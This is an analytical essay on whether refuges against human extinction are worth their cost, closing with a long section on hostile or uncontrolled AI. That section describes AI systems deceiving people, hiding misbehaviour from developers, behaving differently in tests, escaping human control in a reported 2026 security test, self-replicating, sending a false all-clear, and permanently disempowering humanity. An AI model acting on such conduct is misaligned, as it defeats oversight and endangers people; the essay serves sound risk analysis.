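Counting future people adds little to the value of a refuge if agencies discount future lives. Suppose the 100 survivors and their descendants grow in number by 1% a year, with four births a year per 100 people. At a discount rate of 3%, all the births in the rest of human history add up to about 200 present lives. Without discounting, the most favourable version of the refuge would be worth its cost if its survivors had 850,000 descendants, or 85 million if it had a 1% chance of being decisive. Hanson expected billions within 20,000 years. Whether a refuge is worth its cost therefore depends mostly on how much a person living thousands of years from now should count.

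Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They proposed that governments keep their usual methods but also count what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments. The Department of Justice, for example, has counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. Shulman and Thornley calculated that if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for pure longtermist goods, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them, which they considered enough for extensive refuges. The refuge in the example costs $20 million a year, or six cents per American.

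The $5 is hypothetical. The two surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite measured moral opinions, not willingness to pay. One found that people tended to think it good to create happy people. In the other, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. That share rose to 50% after a prompt to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. People may well hold these views and still object to paying for 100 people to live in a mine.

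Shulman and Thornley wanted longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, to make the case for refuges to their fellow citizens and accept the budget that results. They opposed lobbying for more, even in private. As an example of going too far, they described a network of self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents are permanently cut off from the rest of the world. Baum and colleagues described something close to this as the ideal refuge. Shulman and Thornley expected a government to lose public support if it taxed people heavily for such projects. They also thought the first refuges would do most of the good, so stopping at the amount citizens approve would lose little of the benefit.

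### Odds that nobody can check

Nobody can verify a one in 500,000 yearly chance by waiting. Hanson acknowledged that track records are not much use in judging an engineering organization's claim that a dike will fail only once a century, or the police's claim that they will keep order during a collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh made a similar point about extinction, which would take events that are either historically very rare or entirely unprecedented.

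Expert forecasts do not settle whether a refuge is worth its cost. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 1%. Nobody asked the forecasters how likely a refuge would be to prevent extinction, which is even less well known than the chance of extinction.

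Supporters of prevention can answer this objection without relying on extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley pointed out that ordinary pandemics alone would justify their pandemic measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. A refuge would be of hardly any use in a pandemic like COVID-19, so its supporters have to defend the tiny probabilities of extinction.

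Hanson proposed letting people trade on the odds. Ordinary bets on the end of the world are difficult because nobody would be left to collect. *Refuge Markets* (2008), his blog post about a conference talk he gave that summer, proposed selling tickets to a refuge, which he expected to keep their value until very near the end. The refuge would hold 40 expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and 30 amateurs, and would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Each ticket would reserve one of the amateur places on a given date. Hanson called refuges "a cheap way to save humanity from worst-case disasters", but did not expect ticket sales to cover the costs. Others would have to subsidize the refuge for the information and protection it provided.

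A ticket's price would also depend on interest rates, local wealth and much else. To remove those influences, *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each refuge with an equally spartan resort that offers no protection, such as a cheap hotel directly above the refuge. The number of resort tickets that people would trade for one refuge ticket indicates how likely they think a disaster is. Organizers could also sell some tickets that are valid only if, say, a government starts a programme to cool the climate artificially, and others that are valid only if it doesn't. If refuge tickets of the first kind traded for more resort tickets than those of the second, that would suggest traders think the programme makes disaster more likely.

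Ticket prices would be least informative about extinction. Suppose a refuge gives its occupants an even chance of surviving a disaster that kills everyone outside. At $11.8 million per life, a one in 1,000 chance of such a disaster during a six-month stay would add $5,900 to the value of a ticket. Hanson's figure of one in 500,000 a year would add about $6. Smaller disasters, in which a refuge would also save its occupants, are so much more common that they would affect the price far more. The prices might still help compare policies.

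One commenter also expected the people in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as a crisis began. Hanson replied that prices remain useful if there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets, unless that chance depends on the policy under discussion. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, a post on using markets to judge such risks, argues that the main problem is that people are irrational about them and the market can do little to correct their beliefs. That objection is harder to answer, because traders learn from losing money, and someone who underestimates a disaster that happens once in 500,000 years will almost certainly never lose money as a result.

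### Reassurance and prevention

A refuge could also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. If the risk of extinction over 50 years is 1%, the perfect refuge in the example lowers it to 0.99%. If having a refuge made governments slightly less careful about weapons or laboratories, an increase in the risk of one part in 100 would cancel that benefit. If the refuge were decisive only 1% of the time, an increase of one part in 10,000 would be enough. But a refuge for 100 strangers gives a president little personal reason to be less careful. The existing bunkers for senior officials seem more likely to have that effect, because they protect the people who make the decisions.

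The more practical objection is that the money could go to prevention. Beckstead conjectured, without setting out the case in detail, that ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security would do more than refuges to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and that adding to the world's general stock of food, skills and equipment would too.

On the risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, about three-quarters of the catastrophes in question would be existential, meaning that humanity would die out or never recover. As a rough calculation, their $400 billion package would then cost about $530 trillion per existential catastrophe prevented if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and about $107 trillion if it lowers the risk by 0.5 points. At Hanson's rate, the refuge is cheaper than the package if it is decisive more than about 2% of the time in the first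 case, or more than about 9% of the time in the second.

Beckstead's doubts about sole-survivor cases suggest a chance nearer the low end of that range or below it. Someone who cares only about extinction could therefore reasonably disagree with him. Anyone who also counts the 5 billion or more lives that preventing each catastrophe would save should pay for prevention first. Prevention that halves the chance of the catastrophe also halves the value of a refuge.

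Under Shulman and Thornley's proposal, prevention and refuges would not have to compete for funding, because money for prevention would come from the ordinary safety budget and money for refuges from what citizens would give on moral grounds. A philanthropist with a single budget would have to divide it between them.

### What funders have paid for since 2022

GiveWell paid for Beckstead's sceptical study, and he later helped to run the Future Fund. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) said they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November.

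Ulrik Horn, who later designed the inflatable shelter, cited the Future Fund's suggestions in *Fønix* (2022) as one reason to work on a refuge against engineered pandemics. Effective Altruism Sweden, a charity network, supported the project in its early stages, but Horn planned to recruit a team before securing funding. According to a note added to *Fønix*, by May 2023 the project had changed considerably and probably covered the collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

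Much of the other activity has been planning. *Refuges*, a reading list on the EA Forum, where many of these projects look for staff and money, includes an April 2022 appeal for help, a weekend workshop that summer, a dissertation on life in confined spaces and a study of where to put bunkers after a nuclear war. Its most concrete cost estimate is the $10,000 per person in materials that Horn posted in December 2024.

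Materials for 100 people would then cost about $1 million, a thousandth of the price assumed in the example. If there were no other costs, such shelters would match the perfect refuge's $10 trillion per extinction prevented by preventing extinction in only 0.1% of the cases where the perfect refuge would. But they depend on people outside, so they would be least useful if their occupants were the only survivors. The example assumes a refuge that can restart humanity alone in that case.

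## Testing a refuge against hostile or uncontrolled AI

The filters of Horn's inflatable shelter would keep out microbes, but a person with a knife could get in. That hardly matters against a germ, which does not search for survivors, but an AI system might. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people will either use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. If people use AI to start a war or a plague, the disaster may unfold much like those on Hanson's list. If they lose control of a system that can plan, it could keep acting against the survivors, which would weaken almost every step of the case for refuges.

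### No curve to extend

Hanson's argument starts from a record of past disasters, but no AI system has yet caused deaths on the scale of a war or an epidemic. There have been smaller incidents, however. According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test.

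A researcher could rank AI incidents by financial loss or number of computers affected and fit a power law to them. Extending that curve to extinction would assume that the same process produces the smallest and largest incidents. That assumption has some support for wars, because small wars can escalate into large ones, but it is much weaker for AI. Developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so last year's incidents may involve systems that are already out of date. A system able to plan ahead might also avoid minor misbehaviour that would alert its developers, in which case several years without incidents would not be evidence that a large disaster is unlikely. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* raises the related problem that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

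*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems rather than from incident counts. These indicators may help a regulator, but unlike a size distribution, they would not give the frequency of an event large enough to threaten the human species.

Humanity's survival so far is no more informative, because people have used capable chatbots on a large scale for only about four years. By the calculation that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to natural disasters, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be 44% to make four years of survival ten times less likely than if there were no risk, and we can reject a figure that high without a statistical bound.

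Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, writes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0% and 10%. He and his colleagues doubted that such predictions were very useful for making policy, and a range that includes zero is not enough for a government to decide whether to build a refuge.

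### What a search does to the number of survivors

Hanson's soft cutoff, in which some people survive even enormous disasters, assumes that the disaster does not target the last survivors. That is true of a famine, but an AI trying to kill everyone could concentrate on the few who remained.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a catastrophe leaves one person in 10,000 alive, or 820,000 people today. Their numbers grow by 1% a year, as the Māori population did in the simulations, while a search finds and kills a fixed share of them each year. The shares below are hypothetical.

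| Share of survivors found each year | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | Fewer than 100 people left after 13 years |
| 10% | Fewer than 100 people left after 94 years |
| 2% | Fewer than 100 people left after about 880 years |
| 1% | Numbers stay almost constant |
| 0.5% | Numbers double every 140 years |

Humanity recovers if the search is slower than population growth, but dies out, possibly over centuries, if the search is even slightly faster and never stops.

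The table also assumes that the search slows down as survivors become scarce. If it instead found 20,000 people a year however few were left, the 820,000 would last about 53 years, and the final 10,000 would be gone in six months. This would bring back the hard cutoff, leaving almost no time when a few people from a nearby refuge could save the species.

It is unclear which version is closer to the truth. The people still alive after ten years of searching would be those who hide best, which would slow the search. But the searcher would also have more effort available for each remaining person and could learn from its successes, neither of which happens in an ordinary disaster.

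Beckstead counted runaway AI as overkill because it could destroy any survivors. In his three-part bet, a refuge would almost certainly be needed, but the people inside would have almost no chance of surviving. He did not estimate how well a refuge might hide.

A refuge would be hard to hide from a hostile AI. Building the secret rooms that Hanson wanted would involve contractors, permits and years of deliveries, and an AI system with access to computer networks might find the records. The underground refuge that Baum and colleagues preferred would have to release heat from its lamps and machines, which might reveal its location. Selling tickets, as Hanson later proposed, would make the refuge public knowledge.

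Even a well-hidden refuge is likely to be found if the search goes on long enough. With a 1% chance of discovery each year, it would have a 37% chance of staying hidden for a century and about a one in 23,000 chance of staying hidden for a thousand years. Its occupants could not improve those odds by multiplying, because a mine has room for only a limited number of people.

They also would not know when to come out. Cobalt-60 decays on a known schedule, and a thermometer can show when a volcanic winter is over, but neither kind of check works for a hostile AI system. The occupants would depend on scouts and radio, and a system capable of deceiving people could send them a false all-clear.

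### Whether AI could follow people to Mars

A settlement on another planet is an extreme form of distant refuge, and a well-known conversation about one suggests why distance might not help against AI. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes a 2012 meeting between Musk, whose company SpaceX builds rockets, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis replied that AI belonged on that list, since superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of people. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to monitor it.

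The often-quoted remark that AI could follow humans to Mars comes from the *New York Times*, not from Isaacson's account. Business Insider, citing the newspaper, reported that Hassabis made the suggestion and that Musk had not considered the risk. According to UnHerd (2025), the investor Peter Thiel later told the newspaper a version in which Hassabis said, "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars," and Musk went quiet. Thiel connected the exchange with a change of heart that he dated to 2024, twelve years after the meeting Isaacson describes. The conversation about AI as a threat is well attested, because Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the visit, but the exact words about Mars are less certain.

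A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, while a crew takes months. Settlers would rely on computers for their air and water, so hostile software sent by radio could do great harm without a spacecraft making the trip. A settlement that kept its life support off any network would be safer, because an attacker would have to send machines across space. But it would still need supplies from Earth for decades, and an AI that controlled Earth would control those deliveries.

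In 2023 Musk told Isaacson that getting to Mars had become far more pressing. *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (Mironov, 2026) reports a more modest proposal from Musk's interview with the magazine *Tablet*, which was to store archives of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He gave natural disasters, a global war and loss of control over AI as reasons, and warned that a collapse could set technology back by centuries.

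An AI system would have less reason to destroy an archive on the Moon than to pursue settlers. But survivors who had gone back to farming could not get there to read it, and its contents would be of little use to them if a hostile system still controlled the Earth.

### RAND's search for a path to extinction

The best evidence against assuming that a hostile AI would certainly kill everyone comes from RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They examined only whether an AI system could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They did not count a global catastrophe or a collapse of society as extinction.

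RAND researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to refute it with three scenarios, which Vermeer summarized in *Scientific American*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusions on each.

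| Scenario | RAND's conclusion | What a refuge could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Little, since many people would survive elsewhere |
| Engineered disease | Not possible to rule out | Serve as one more isolated community |
| Climate manipulation | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Delay the deaths of its occupants |

Vermeer's team considered an AI system that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and concluded that the explosions, fallout and cooling would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and even strikes on the places with the most fuel to burn would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

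Disease worried Vermeer's team more. Vermeer thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, though Rodriguez had judged extinction more likely than not with so few. The team nonetheless thought that engineered disease could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI system would have to find another way to infect or kill them.

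Those communities are in effect refuges, like Western Australia in 2020 or the uncontacted peoples on Beckstead's list. The finding therefore supports the idea that isolation can save the species, and also Beckstead's point that isolation would happen without anyone building a mine, provided the communities heard the warning in time.

Vermeer's team did not count ordinary global warming as an extinction threat, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Some of these gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A refuge would have to last at least as long, so this scenario belongs with Beckstead's cases of lasting environmental damage.

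RAND concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. The climate scenario came close to refuting the team's hypothesis, so it is a mistake to cite RAND for the claim that AI could not cause extinction. The Sociable also quotes a warning that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that even if enough people survived the first disaster, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next. Beckstead had left such sequences out.

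Vermeer's team thought an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The last is the most important for a refuge, because people who survived a collapse would die only if something kept pursuing them.

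### Objections to RAND's conclusion

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that works on extinction risks, responded with a post titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. A commenter on the post disputes RAND's picture of a campaign against a resisting population, arguing that once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it. The commenter adds that an AI system in control would be in no hurry and could use some people against others, as genocidal governments have done.

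If that is right, the system would not need all four capabilities at the start. Once in charge of a working society, it could have people build whatever it lacked, including machines to replace them. Isolated communities would be safe only until it searched for them. In the model above, this is a slow search that never ends, and humanity survives only if its population grows faster than the search can reduce it.

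This reply assumes complete and permanent control, which is most of what needs to be proved. No human government has controlled the whole Earth, and none has kept its own territory for more than a small part of history. Permanent control is easier to imagine for an AI system, which would not age or need a successor, but the system would still have to avoid being damaged, divided or replaced by a rival for as long as the search took.

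Another commenter thought RAND had overestimated how far robotics still has to develop. Progress in robotics affects how much control an AI could have over physical systems, and evidence from the next few years can settle the disagreement.

An older sceptical essay, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, is closer to RAND's view. It disputes the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one, citing less intelligent species that drove more intelligent ones extinct. It proposes watching for checkpoints along any path to extinction, to show when a hypothetical risk has become pressing. RAND's four capabilities can serve as such checkpoints if observers can detect them.

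*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 analysis that distinguished collapse from extinction, accepts part of each position. It argues that a case for extinction has to explain separately why human intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and that an AI system able to devastate the world's institutions would still need another way to kill everyone left. Blocking one essential step on a path to extinction lowers the risk from that path but leaves other paths open.

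The paper argues that a system could cause catastrophe without hostility, if its designers specified its objective badly or if more resources and freedom of action helped it complete an unrelated task. RAND's team, by contrast, held that a system would have to aim for extinction to cause it.

The two positions are partly compatible. An AI system probably could not track down the last isolated communities by accident. But people have driven many species extinct without meaning to, by clearing forests or bringing rats to islands, and a system that cared nothing about humans might likewise change the land, water or air for its own purposes until nobody could live there. An indifferent system would be less likely than a hostile one to attack a refuge, so the occupants might last much longer, but they would still have nowhere habitable to go when they came out.

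### How far AI systems had the four capabilities in late 2026

A hostile objective is the hardest of the four capabilities to measure. It is also the easiest to supply, because a person could deliberately give one to a system. Vermeer also thought it plausible that developers could unintentionally create a system with all four capabilities. A hostile objective does no harm on its own, so this checkpoint matters mainly in combination with the others.

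RAND reported that by mid-2025 researchers had seen warning signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models, abilities that would help a system escape human oversight. The same paper found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on what the best warning signs would be. Developers did most of the monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders.

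The July 2026 incident is limited evidence that AI could take control of physical systems. It shows that advanced models can break into another company's computers without permission, and computers run most power stations and factories. But getting into one start-up's network falls far short of controlling a weapons system or an industry for months while its owners try to take it back.

Robots would make that easier. Another RAND paper warns that widespread robots, possibly numbering in the millions, could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also predicts that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and says owners could reduce the danger by following existing good practice for securing such machines.

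Operating without people is the ability AI systems are furthest from having. They need chips, electricity and cooling, and people staff the mines, factories and power stations that supply all three. The Sociable quotes RAND's judgement that, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

A hostile AI system that had killed its maintainers would face the same problem as the occupants of a refuge, who could not make spare parts for their own machines. It would need replacement chips, which come from one of the most complex supply chains in the world, and robots that could run that supply chain and repair each other.

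That is good reason to think that an AI system of 2026 could not have kept up a search for decades. It is weaker reassurance about a refuge that opens now and has to operate for 50 years, because AI and robotics will keep improving. An AI system could also wait to turn on people until it no longer needed them, so its dependence on them might delay a catastrophe without making it smaller.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

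A refuge helps people escape a disaster, but people could lose control to AI without any disaster occurring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and irreversible collapse. People and institutions might hand over one decision after another because automated systems seemed more reliable. Each step could be reasonable, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. Humanity might remain numerous and prosperous but never regain meaningful influence over its future.

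The paper separates the total risk into two parts:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Here $E$ is any of the three permanent outcomes, $C$ is a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once such a catastrophe has happened. The formula follows from the rules of probability, and the paper gives no numbers for it.

Refuges can affect only $Q$, the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome after a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, $Q$ is 90%, and the chance of gradual disempowerment is 2%. The total risk is then 1% plus 2%, or 3%. Raising $Q$ to 95% would reduce the total to 2.5%, and raising it to 100% would still leave the 2% risk of gradual disempowerment.

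Raising $Q$ to 100% would also take more than keeping people alive. If a group survived in a mine while a hostile system ran everything above it, they would escape extinction but still be disempowered. They could recover only if the system stopped, failed or left them alone.

Under gradual disempowerment, people would have no clear signal to enter the refuge. A permanently occupied refuge might keep a small community independent, but only as long as the rest of the world left it alone. Beckstead notes that largely uncontacted peoples, who are in a similar position, sometimes suffer oppression. He excludes the rise of a totalitarian regime from his analysis, partly because refuges would do little to reduce its harm, and the same reasoning applies to permanent rule by AI.

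### Where a refuge could still help

If people use AI to design a germ or start a war, and nothing searches for the survivors afterwards, the earlier analysis of refuges still applies. AI would make the catastrophe more likely or more severe. If it made an extinction-threatening engineered pandemic ten times as likely, a refuge's cost per extinction prevented would fall to a tenth.

The attackers might search for survivors for a while. But they would face the same germ or fallout as everyone else, and they would need food, fuel and followers to keep searching. Once they gave up or died, they would no longer be a danger.

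In the disease scenario, RAND relied on communities to isolate themselves. Isolation could fail against germs that spread before anyone falls ill, or that live in soil and water, as mirror bacteria might. A refuge that is always occupied and filters its air would protect against both. Protection from such germs is the strongest case for a refuge in a world with powerful AI, and it doesn't require the refuge to withstand an intelligent opponent.

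A refuge might also outlast a hostile AI system that could not maintain itself. Suppose such a system has a 10% chance of finding each refuge every year, and breaks down after ten years for lack of parts. A single refuge would then have a 35% chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one of five survived would be 88%. If the system could run for a century, the chance that any of the five survived would fall to about one in 7,500.

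| Years the search lasts | One refuge survives | At least one of five survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 88% |
| 30 | 4% | 19% |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 7,500 |

The figures for five refuges assume that the system finds each one independently. If one company built them all and kept a list, the system would only need to find the list. To protect against this kind of disaster, builders would need separate suppliers, no network connections, little detectable heat and a reason for everyone involved to keep quiet. Those requirements conflict with the open recruitment, regular crew changes and outside inspection that make a refuge safer in other disasters.

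Such a refuge could be a worthwhile investment even with a low chance of success, because forecasters consider AI much more dangerous than Hanson's wars. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 1%, near the lower end of the range Vermeer reported. That is about one in 7,400 a year, almost 70 times Hanson's soft-cutoff rate for wars. With the same $1 billion cost and 50 years of operation as before, a refuge that prevented extinction in 1% of those cases would cost about $15 trillion per extinction prevented, compared with $10 trillion for the perfect refuge against war.

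This comparison depends entirely on the 1%, for which nobody has any evidence. If the refuge made the difference in only one of 10,000 cases, the cost would be $1,500 trillion. Beckstead's expectation that a hostile AI system would destroy any survivors implies a low probability that the refuge would help, while RAND's doubts about machines that maintain themselves suggest a higher one.

Prevention has an easier standard to meet. To match the refuge that works in 1% of cases, $1 billion spent on prevention would have to cut the risk of extinction from AI by only a hundredth of its present level, and preventing extinction would also save the billions of people outside the refuge. Vermeer recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would also reduce the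 danger from disasters unrelated to AI.
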